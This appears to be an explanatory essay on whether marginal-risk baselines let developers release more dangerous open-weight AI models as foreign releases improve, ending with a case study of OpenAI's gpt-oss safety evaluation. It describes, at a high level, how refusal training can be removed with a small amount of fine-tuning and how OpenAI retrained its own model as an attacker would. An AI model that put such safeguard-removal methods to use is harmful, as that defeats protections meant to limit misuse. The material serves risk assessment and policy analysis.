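# Whether Foreign Open-Weight Releases Raise the Limit on What Western AI Developers May Publish

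## Open weights, release thresholds and baselines

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, modify and, with enough computing hardware, run. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Once a developer has published them, it cannot recall the model. The developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a chatbot or a programming interface. Other developers publish their weights, and the strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI.

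Open-weight models are usually not "open source", though people often call them that. Developers tend to publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, and some attach licence conditions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-step scale, from models that outsiders cannot access to models released with data, code and no limits on use. The weights alone are enough for misuse, because they carry the capability.

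Publishing weights has large benefits. Researchers can study a model's internals, hospitals and banks can run it without sending records to a third party, and local developers can adapt it to languages that commercial providers neglect. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most universities and small firms will have one to modify only if someone else publishes it.

### What a developer gives up

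A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, ban an account, repair a filter when someone finds a way around it, and switch the model off. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer permanently loses all of these options once it releases the weights. A copy on a private machine sends nothing back to its developer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a download page, which stops casual users, but they cannot remove copies people have already made.

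The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which is easy to remove. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reports that a few dozen training examples and some minutes of work can undo even methods designed to resist tampering. In an experiment with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that keeping dangerous material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added afterwards. However, a model that never learned dangerous information can still use it if an attacker supplies it in the prompt.

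That limit appears in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Tse and colleagues grant that retraining the largest open models takes serious hardware and skill, but a single capable team can strip out the safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to download. They therefore want developers to judge weights by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of them, and to set the limit on dangerous capability lower for an open release than for a hosted model of the same strength. The position is notable because Z.AI itself publishes weights near the frontier.

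### Safety frameworks and release thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and release decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, credits METR with the idea and says the first company adopted such a policy in 2023. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. In these policies, companies usually promise to take specified actions if a model reaches specified capabilities. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), by Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, describes two thresholds that companies apply in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible without extra protection, such as PhD-level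 biology in a scenario about biological weapons. When a model crosses it, the company adds safeguards and then checks whether the remaining risk falls within an acceptable deployment threshold.

Publishing weights breaks this sequence in the middle, because downloaders can remove most of the safeguards that a company would add. Developers then have to rely mainly on the capability test, which they use to apply a release threshold, the level of dangerous capability or risk above which they will not publish weights. Tse and colleagues turn this into three zones: full publication in the green zone, staged release or access for vetted users in the yellow, and no release in the red. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI companies, which mostly set their own thresholds, with American aviation, where the federal regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents may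 happen. The companies base their thresholds on capability, which they can test, rather than on risk, which also depends on who attacks and how well everyone else defends.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, whoever caused it. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds compared with a stated baseline, which can be the state of the world or a set of existing models.

An invented example shows the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of large cyberattack would be 1 per cent in a world without modern AI, and is 3 per cent today because attackers can already download capable models. (Assume for simplicity that attackers use the best model they can get.) A company then publishes a slightly better model, which raises the absolute risk to 3.2 per cent. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points compared with the world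 just before the release, and 2.2 points compared with a world without modern AI. Both marginal figures are correct, so a company's statement of marginal risk is incomplete without the baseline.

Marginal risk is hard to define, but it is useful mainly because it is easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little data. Nobody can therefore show that the true chance of one is 3 per cent rather than 0.3. A comparison needs much less evidence. In an uplift study, an experimenter gives two groups the same task, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and measures how much better the first group does. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *MARIA* for companies that want to replace an existing process with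 an AI system. *MARIA* argues that the correct answers needed to judge either one may arrive late, be too expensive or never exist, but that the difference between the two can still be measured.

A second reason is fairness. A rule that blocked a model for repeating information found in any library would impose a burden without preventing harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defends attention to marginal risk for this reason, as a way to keep restrictions in proportion to the danger.

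Estimating marginal risk is still difficult, because an uplift study measures only extra ability, and researchers must then estimate how much risk that ability adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure that starts by estimating every step of an attack scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and only then adds the models. Estimating the added risk therefore requires an absolute estimate of the risk without the models. According to the paper, no earlier period can serve as a baseline for scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control.

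### Where the idea came from

The concept took its current form in the debate over open models in early 2024, when the US government was preparing a report on the risks and benefits of widely available weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that studies often treated accurate information from an open model, for example about pandemic pathogens, as evidence of danger, although the same information was on the internet.

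"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add. An analyst should name the threat and the attacker, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, give evidence of what open models add, judge how hard the added risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties. Six of the seven published studies that the paper checked against this list were incomplete. Using the same method, the paper judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could tune an open image generator to a particular person and many such generators ran on a phone. These judgements applied to the models of early 2024. By mid-2026 AISI was testing downloadable models on simulated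 network break-ins of 32 steps, so the judgement on software vulnerabilities is now mostly of historical interest.

Kapoor and colleagues' six steps start from a world without open models and assess what open models as a group add to search engines, textbooks and hosted AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, quotes an earlier brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others that similarly measures open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". Comparing one open model with another that is already out is a different exercise, though Kapoor and colleagues did leave room for other baselines. They also warned that the method was not a complete guide to release decisions, because it neither weighs benefits against risks nor accounts for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Even so, companies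 have since included marginal risk in their release decisions.

### The possible baselines

A developer that wants to state a marginal risk has at least six baselines to choose from.

A release threshold can use human performance as its baseline. On a virology test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, leading models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Rival companies cannot shift this baseline by releasing models, but it does not distinguish between models that beat the experts. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) calls for stricter methods and fuller reporting before anyone relies on such comparisons.

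A developer can use a fixed past date as its baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum in June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial risk assessments. The Forum values the consistency of a fixed date but doubts that one company could keep to it while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It adds that real threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a fixed baseline misses those changes.

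The developer's own previous model is a convenient baseline because the company has both models and can run identical tests on them, but it is a poor baseline for open weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope. A company could reach any level of risk over a series of releases if each one added only a little more than the last.

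Companies also compare their models with a competitor's. If the competitor's model is hosted, they are partly guessing, since outsiders rarely know what protections another company has in place.

The best open-weight model is a more solid baseline. Microsoft, for example, considers available open-weight models when it measures what a new model adds. The developer can download the rival model, retrain it for harmful tasks and put it through the same tests as its own. This baseline is also unusually durable, because nobody can restrict or withdraw weights that are already on thousands of disks. If a company hosts the model instead, it can tighten the filters or retire the model, and the comparison then becomes stricter again.

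The last candidate baseline is the best closed model. Tse and colleagues use it to decide how much testing an open release needs: the most for a model that exceeds the closed frontier, less for one that equals it, and only light measures for one well below it. But equal capability does not mean equal risk, because only the closed model has monitoring and account bans to limit misuse. The difference in risk depends on how well these protections work. Users have broken through the safeguards of hosted models too, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that a closed release is safe just because it is closed.

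### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Human experts working without AI and a sufficiently early fixed date are therefore pre-AI baselines, while the best open-weight and closed models are post-AI baselines. The developer's own last model fits neither definition neatly, because it is modern AI but may be far less dangerous than other available models.

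Alaga and Chen found that developers' published safety policies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. Amazon's policy, for example, measures what a model adds beyond public research and "existing tools", such as internet search. Williams and colleagues could conclude only that "existing tools" might include another company's chatbot. This ambiguity matters a great deal because the threshold stays fixed under the pre-AI reading but moves with every release under the post-AI one.

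Alaga and Chen worry about a drift towards post-AI baselines, in which each new model looks safe compared with the previous one while their combined danger grows past what anyone would have accepted at the start. They recommend that developers state which baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They do not ask developers to abandon post-AI comparisons.

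### One model, three verdicts

The invented numbers from earlier show how much the choice of baseline matters. The new model brings the yearly chance of the attack to 3.2 per cent. Suppose its developer publishes the weights if the model raises the chance by no more than 0.5 percentage points, gives access only to vetted users if it raises it by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and withholds the model if it raises it by more. Suppose also that the chance would be 2.2 per cent if the developer's own last model were the best available to attackers.

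| Baseline | Yearly chance at the baseline | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| World without modern AI | 1.0% | 2.2 points | Withhold |
| Developer's own last model | 2.2% | 1.0 point | Vetted users only |
| Best open-weight model | 3.0% | 0.2 points | Publish |

Every row describes the same model, with the same absolute risk of 3.2 per cent. Only the comparison differs, and in most cases the developer chooses it. The comparison in the bottom row is still legitimate, because the risk stays at 3 per cent if the developer withholds its model. Withholding it would therefore lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points and deprive everyone of the benefits of the release. But the 3 per cent is itself the result of earlier releases, whose developers may have made the same calculation.

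If a Western developer judges its releases by the danger they add, does that standard let it publish a more dangerous model once a Chinese developer has published a more capable open-weight one? If so, could any rule for releasing weights keep risk at a fixed level while developers elsewhere keep publishing?

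## The argument that each foreign release raises the limit

The argument that a foreign release widens what a Western developer may publish has four premises.

1. A developer may publish a model's weights if the model adds little danger to what is already available.
2. What is already available includes open-weight models from other countries.
3. Foreign developers keep publishing more capable models, and nobody can withdraw the ones already out.
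4. The developer has no fixed cap that would stop it at some level of danger, whatever others have published.

If all four hold, the level of danger that the developer may publish rises as foreign models improve, and it rises without limit.

This conclusion is about permission. A company may have no model at the permitted level, or may prefer to sell access to it, and then a more generous limit changes nothing. The words "without limit" also need a slightly stronger version of premise 3. Suppose foreign models kept improving, but each gained only half as much as the one before: 10 points on some scale of danger, then 5, then 2.5. They would improve forever and never gain more than 20 points in total. So foreign models have to improve past any level that a developer might want to rule out. (For practical purposes it is enough that they pass the level at which a release would be intolerable.)

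### Facts and choices

Only premise 3 is a claim about facts outside the developer's control. The other three are policy choices, and a developer could drop any of them by rewriting its safety framework. Premise 1 also depends on a factual belief that a model similar to an existing one does little extra harm.

The idea that openness should be judged by its marginal risk has wide support. The first *International AI Safety Report* recorded a "high-level consensus" in favour of this, though its examples of what to compare with were closed models and other technologies, and it did not mention earlier open-weight models. Tse and colleagues also accept the test, and think an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

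*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses the argument mathematically by treating withholding as a delay. If a laboratory keeps its weights private, a capable attacker will eventually find a substitute by stealing weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers, buying access through a middleman or downloading a foreign release. Each route has a yearly rate, and these rates sum to λ. The chance that the attacker still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publication helps only an attacker who has no substitute yet, so e^(−λt) is also the share of the model's usefulness that publication would add by that date.

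Commey's starting value of λ for sophisticated attackers is 0.95, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years. At a horizon of one year, publication adds 39 per cent of the model's usefulness to these attackers. If more frequent foreign releases doubled λ, publication would add only 15 per cent. Defenders with few resources wait longer, about 1.43 years on average, so withholding a model can delay them more than the attackers.

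Under the same formula, the reasoning can fail for casual attackers who would never steal or copy a model. Their rate is near zero, so publication gives them almost its full benefit. A foreign open-weight release weakens this objection more than a theft would, because casual attackers can download it too. The reasoning can also fail if the substitute is inadequate for the task. For example, a model that finds software vulnerabilities may not replace one that breaks into networks on its own. Commey does not conclude that publishing is generally better, because casual misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh the gains to defenders. Each of the four release policies Commey models is best for some values of the inputs.

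Commey's model takes the rates as given and evaluates a single release, assuming that other developers' behaviour stays the same. It can therefore justify every decision in a series without establishing whether the whole series is safe. This matters to whether releases create a ratchet, a process in which each release raises the permitted level and nothing lowers it again.

Others reject premise 1 outright. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter of the AI researcher David Krueger, describes a hypothetical biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance every month of starting a pandemic. If its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless, their own conduct would still be unacceptable. The post objects less to any single decision than to a norm that lets each developer take the others' recklessness as given. It argues that developers should be coordinating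 to build nothing that poses an unacceptable risk, and that this norm makes such coordination harder.

The foreign models in Premise 2 certainly exist, but whoever writes the rule decides whether to count them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually preferred marginal risk as the measure for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but found it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whose. It warned that if the baseline also included models that competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, criticises Microsoft on similar grounds, because Microsoft's comparison with available open-weight models makes its assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

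There is strong evidence that premise 3 has held so far. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. It is less certain that the Chinese developers will keep publishing. Western developers have to take these releases as given, but the Chinese developers choose to make each one and could change their practice. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners because of the model's potential for misuse, then to a wider group, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A company that delays releasing weights for this reason might later decide to withhold them.

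Premise 4 is false for any developer that has a cap and would enforce it. Tse and colleagues propose a red zone that works like a cap, with red lines in areas such as biology and cyber offence. They also ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the appropriate threshold. After such a review, a developer might lower its threshold because total risk has grown, which would work against a ratchet, or raise it because stronger models are already everywhere, which would not. Likewise, a cap does not refute premise 4 if the company may lift it as soon as a competitor passes it.

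### A small model

A few invented numbers make the argument easier to check. They are an illustration only and do not estimate the danger of any real model. Let L be the most dangerous capability available in open weights, and x the dangerous capability of the model that a developer wants to publish. C is a fixed cap, and d is the increase that the developer tolerates. There are three rules to compare:

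- Fixed cap: publish if x is at most C.
- Relative rule: publish if x is at most L + d.
- Combined rule: publish if x is at most C and also at most L + d.

After every release, L becomes the larger of its old value and x. L never falls, because published weights stay available. Let L start at 40, with d = 4 and C = 60. Two developers follow the same rule and take turns publishing the most dangerous model it permits.

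| Release | Fixed cap permits | Relative rule permits | Combined rule permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 60 | 52 | 52 |
| 4 | 60 | 56 | 56 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 60 |

Under the relative rule, L is 40 + 4n after n releases, so it reaches the cap of 60 at the fifth release and passes it at the sixth, although no release adds more than 4 points. The fixed cap lets the first developer jump 20 points at once, which leaves defenders no time to adjust. The combined rule prevents both the jump and the endless climb, but only if both developers follow it. If one ignores the cap, L passes 60 anyway while the other developer stays at 60, because a company's cap limits only what that company contributes and L depends on everyone.

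Choosing a smaller d does not solve the problem, because a developer can satisfy any marginal limit by making smaller releases more often, as *marginal risk is bs* points out. With d = 2 the developers need ten releases to reach 60, but if they publish twice as often they get there on the same day. The post suggests that a rule could instead limit the rate of increase over time, but says nobody seems to have proposed one.

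It also matters whether d is a number of points or a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the developers in the example tolerated a 10 per cent increase, the first step would still be 4 points, but every later step would be larger. They would pass the cap at the fifth release, with L at 64.4. This growth is exponential, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of it if developers use existing models as their baseline.

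The example favours the relative rule by simplifying each model's danger to a single number. A real model may be weaker than its rivals at hacking but stronger at biology. A developer that compared only overall scores could publish such a model because it matched its rivals overall, and still raise the highest level of capability available in biology.

### Followers and leapfroggers

A pure follower has d = 0 and publishes only what others have already matched or passed. Suppose foreign developers release models at 50, 60 and then 70. The follower's limit rises from 40 to 50, 60 and 70, and the follower publishes a model at each new level. L would have taken the same path without it. Whether a second model at the same level does harm in other ways is a separate question. The follower has never raised the highest danger available, but it has published a model 30 points above anything its rule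 permitted at the start, without changing the rule. OpenAI warned about the effect of a series of releases when it published its gpt-oss models.

The follower's limit rises only because at least one other developer is not a follower. If every developer, including the leader, adopted d = 0, L would stay at 40 permanently.

Developers with a positive d can raise L themselves by leapfrogging each other, as in the table. Each counts the other's last release in its baseline, even though the other's rule allowed that release only because of the developer's own previous one. Excluding a developer's own models from its baseline would not help much. It would stop a lone developer at 44, since the best model from anyone else would remain at 40. But two developers would still count each other's models, so the sequence would still be 44, 48, 52.

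Reality may lie between the follower and the leapfroggers. Suppose a Western developer has d = 4, but foreign developers keep to their own schedule whatever it does, and their models gain 10 points a year. A Western release 4 points ahead of them then brings that level of danger forward by about five months, after which the foreign models catch up. The long-run path of L stays the same, and the harm from the release is the time that defenders lose. If foreign developers instead learn from the release or hurry to beat it, L rises faster. The harm done by a Western developer that publishes slightly ahead therefore depends on how foreign developers respond.

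Commercial competition gives reason to expect leapfrogging. In the competition model of *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), an AI company that pulls slightly ahead of equal rivals raises its market share from 27 to 46 per cent, and one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14 per cent. The companies never release in the same month. The lead changes eight to twelve times a year if a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of annual revenue, and two to three times a year if it costs 4 to 6 per cent. The five steps from 40 to 60 would take five to eight months at the faster pace and about two years at the slower one. These speeds are at best a rough guide, because the model concerns profit, and a company that gives its weights away probably earns less from being ahead.

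The limit can rise faster with more developers. *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month, for a total of 10 per cent. In the small model, this happens only if they publish one after another, each measuring from the previous release. If ten developers all publish at 44 in the same week, L stays at 44. The post concedes in a footnote that the risks from different developers overlap, so each developer adds less than an equal share of the total. In one reader's invented example, two developers create an 86.4 per cent chance of catastrophe and a third raises it only to 89.3 per cent.

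### Errors in measuring the baseline

So far we have assumed that developers know L exactly. In practice they have to estimate it from tests, and the errors tend to raise the limit even when each score is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose four open-weight models all have a true level of 40, and a developer's tests score each one with an independent standard error of 3 points. If the developer takes the highest score as its estimate of L, it uses the score with the largest upward error. With normally distributed errors, the highest of four scores is about 3 points too high on average. The developer therefore reads 43 and permits itself 47, which is 7 points above the true level instead of the 4 it intended. With ten equally good models, the estimate would be about 4.6 points too high.

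This turns even a pure follower into a leapfrogger, because it will publish up to 43 while believing it is only matching what exists. If rivals catch up between releases, so that four equal models always share the lead, the true steps are about 7 points long and developers with d = 4 pass the cap at the third release instead of the sixth. The excess is smaller when one model is clearly ahead of the rest, and in this example a developer could remove it by retesting the top scorer and using only the new result.

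Mistakes in scoring the baseline do not cancel out over time. A developer that scores it too low holds back a model it could have published, and can correct the mistake the next month. If it scores the baseline too high and publishes a model more dangerous than the true baseline, it cannot take the weights back, and that model becomes part of the true baseline for everyone.

Williams and colleagues describe the same problem without numbers. A company may overestimate a rival's model and use the estimate to justify weakening its own safeguards, especially if it relies on public claims that are incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. Open weights make the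 comparison easier, but a developer that tries harder to elicit dangerous abilities from the rival's model than from its own will still bias the result towards release.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two mechanisms by which comparison with competitors could erode safety standards. Their brief covers safeguards of every kind, including those on hosted models, but both mechanisms apply to the release of weights.

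One risk is a sudden "race to the bottom". When companies measure risk against their competitors, the least responsible one can set the baseline for the industry, and a single defector may lead the others to weaken their safeguards to keep up. In the small model, suppose a defector publishes at 70 while L is still 40. Every developer with d = 4 can now go to 74, and a pure follower can go to 70, even if the defector never publishes again. Choosing a small d therefore offers almost no protection. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that irresponsible actors could release risky models and shift the baseline for everyone.

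The other mechanism is gradual, and Williams and colleagues call it the "boiling frog". Each company reasonably judges its own contribution to the risk to be small, and the total grows without anyone noticing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases over successive open-weight releases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk, even if the marginal risk of each release appears acceptable. Tse and colleagues repeat the warning, with Z.AI as co-author. An industry body, an international panel of experts and a Chinese developer therefore agree that the mechanism is possible, but their warnings do not measure how far it has already gone.

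Gradual erosion is harder to catch because each decision looks acceptable on its own. An auditor who looked only at the fifth release in the table would see an increase of 4 points, the same as at the first. They would see the total increase of 20 points only by comparing the result with the starting point. Later steps may also do more harm than earlier steps of the same size, since Commey allows for harm to grow more than proportionally as attackers gain on defenders. If harm rose with the square of L, for instance, the step from 60 to 64 would do about 50% more harm than the step from 40 to 44.

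### What would stop the process

A binding cap would make premise 4 false. In the example, a developer that adopts the cap stops at 60, however many foreign models exceed that level. L itself stops rising only if the leading developers adopt the cap too.

The danger could also saturate, meaning that more capability no longer helps an attacker. If a model already gives all the guidance a person needs to make a certain weapon, and the remaining obstacle is getting the materials, a better model adds nothing to that danger. The permitted capability would keep rising while the risk levelled off. But the risk might level off only after it had become very high, and saturation in one area is weak evidence of saturation in another. Models may have little room left to improve at writing fraudulent emails while still improving quickly at breaking into networks.

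Better defences would have a similar effect. Tse and colleagues' thresholds depend on how much harm a society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year may be acceptable a few years later, once DNA synthesis companies screen their orders or hospitals have stronger network security. A cap that rises for this reason is not a ratchet, because the risk behind it has not grown. Open releases can improve defences, since defenders can run and adapt the models themselves. Tse and colleagues add that this benefit depends on whether defences spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers. If L gains 10 points a year, defences have to offset that gain every year.

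Finally, foreign releases could end because the companies decide to charge for their best models, judge them too dangerous, or are forbidden by a government to publish them. That would make premise 3 false and stop a pure follower's limit from rising, but would not lower it. Western developers could still leapfrog one another. If the last foreign model stood at 52, two Western companies with d = 4 and no cap would pass 60 at their third release.

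## How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of the language models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a licence that lets anyone modify them and use them commercially. It also published its reasons for thinking the release safe, including a comparison with three Chinese open-weight models. This is the best-documented case of a developer applying a relative test to its own weights.

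OpenAI concentrated its safety testing on the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion of them to process each token (roughly a word). It runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. On general reasoning and coding tests, it scored close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time.

### Two questions

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b without modifying it and found it below High capability in all three. It then investigated two further questions, which it sets out in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

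1. Could an attacker retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cyber?
2. Would publishing it significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models?

OpenAI answered no to both questions. The first compares the model with a fixed cap and the second compares it with what people can already download, so together they resemble the combined rule. OpenAI asked the second question only about biology, where gpt-oss-120b was most capable.

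Even the cap involves a comparison, because a model reaches High capability in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual" help in creating known biological threats, meaning help they could not have got otherwise. The cap therefore stays fixed only as long as OpenAI does not count newer AI models as part of what novices already have.

In OpenAI's technical paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that they gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to the change in harmful capability relative to existing technology, because a developer can do so little after releasing the weights. The same fact could support the opposite emphasis, since a developer that cannot correct a mistake later has more reason to worry about the total risk, including the part that others have already created.

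### Retraining the model as an attacker would

Attackers can retrain gpt-oss, so testing only the released version would have revealed little about the worst case. Wallace and colleagues therefore retrained the model as an attacker might, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. They first produced a version that complied with harmful requests. They then trained one copy to perform as well as possible in biology, with access to web search, and another to do the same in hacking competitions. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

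OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. METR, which reviewed the method, notes that this leaves out better-resourced actors who might raise the danger by accident. If a biology start-up did major retraining for its own purposes and then published the result, any misuse of that model would fall outside the scenario OpenAI tested.

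OpenAI had also tried to limit the danger earlier, by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. This seems to have achieved little, since Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without the same cut. Filtering worked much better in AISI's experiment with EleutherAI, perhaps because that experiment aimed to keep the dangerous material out altogether. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may not gain much by putting the data back, because halving it did not noticeably weaken the model.

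They did not test this, however, and they list it among the ways in which they may have underestimated a determined attacker. Their training sets were fairly small, and the software that let the model use tools was simple. (Asking the model the same biology question many times and taking the most common answer did not help.)

### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Qwen 3 Thinking from Alibaba. They also compared it with o3, a stronger, hosted-only OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged to be below High capability. They used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could extract from the hosted model.

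OpenAI used four main biology tests. The first was a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up only by working in the field. The second, ProtocolQA, asks the model to find the error in a published laboratory procedure. The third required long written answers about the stages of a biological attack. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, resembles ProtocolQA but uses 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that are not online. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, ran four more tests on pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge.

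| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80% (consensus) | Comparable to Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers | About 20% | Within noise of all three | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Significantly better than all three | Worse |
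| SecureBio's four tests, on average | 22% on the full virology test | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | Similar |

On three of OpenAI's four tests, at least one Chinese model came close to the retrained gpt-oss-120b. On the fourth, TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss-120b was ahead of the other open models by a statistically significant margin even before retraining. This result probably deserves more than a quarter of the weight, because the procedures were new and so couldn't have been in any model's training data, and because hands-on troubleshooting is one of the hardest skills for novices to learn from books. However, every model, including o3, scored below the 80th-percentile expert.

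The lead of 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues used 101 virology questions that did not need images, and a score near 50 per cent on that many questions has a standard error of about 5 points. Averaging four tests reduces this error, but a lead of 3 points could still be partly luck. SecureBio also gave the model design tasks and tried by hand to get dangerous help from it. Across all this work, OpenAI reports that the retrained model was generally above DeepSeek R1-0528 but below o3 in reliability and depth.

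SecureBio has kept using three of the four tests, most recently in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, so a developer could in principle compare later models with the August 2025 level.

### The cyber results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, then tested it on harder ones written for professionals. The gain from this training was within the margin of error, and OpenAI puts the result 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of them. That may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed long before making that many attempts.

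OpenAI also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole break-in. All models scored zero unless they had hints. OpenAI's two documents differ on this point, because according to the model card no model solved any of the networks even with hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long a command would take or abandoned a promising approach too early.

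These results no longer reflect the most capable models. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" cyber risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). AISI later tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks and found that it performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

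Because o3 was the only baseline, gpt-oss-120b passed the cyber part of the assessment only by staying under the fixed cap. OpenAI's documents give no cyber scores for the Chinese models, so they do not show whether gpt-oss-120b was better at hacking than every model people could already download.

### Was the comparison fair?

Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model but not the Chinese ones, so they say their comparison underestimates the worst that the Chinese models could do. They tried to correct for this in part by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web search. If similar retraining had raised DeepSeek's score on SecureBio's tests by 4 points, their model's lead of 3 to 5 points would have almost disappeared.

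This is the safer way for a relative test to be wrong, because it makes the new model look further ahead than it is. The measured lead is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much gpt-oss-120b added on these tests.

The comparison gives a less cautious estimate of how much gpt-oss added to the danger, because it covered only test scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored how easy each model is to retrain and run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), points out that the Chinese models are much larger, with 235 billion parameters for what is presumably the Qwen model OpenAI used, 671 billion for DeepSeek R1 and a trillion for Kimi K2. Even if someone compressed Kimi K2 as tightly as OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b, its weights alone would fill seven 80-gigabyte GPUs, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one. DeepSeek R1 also uses about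 seven times as many parameters for each token as gpt-oss-120b.

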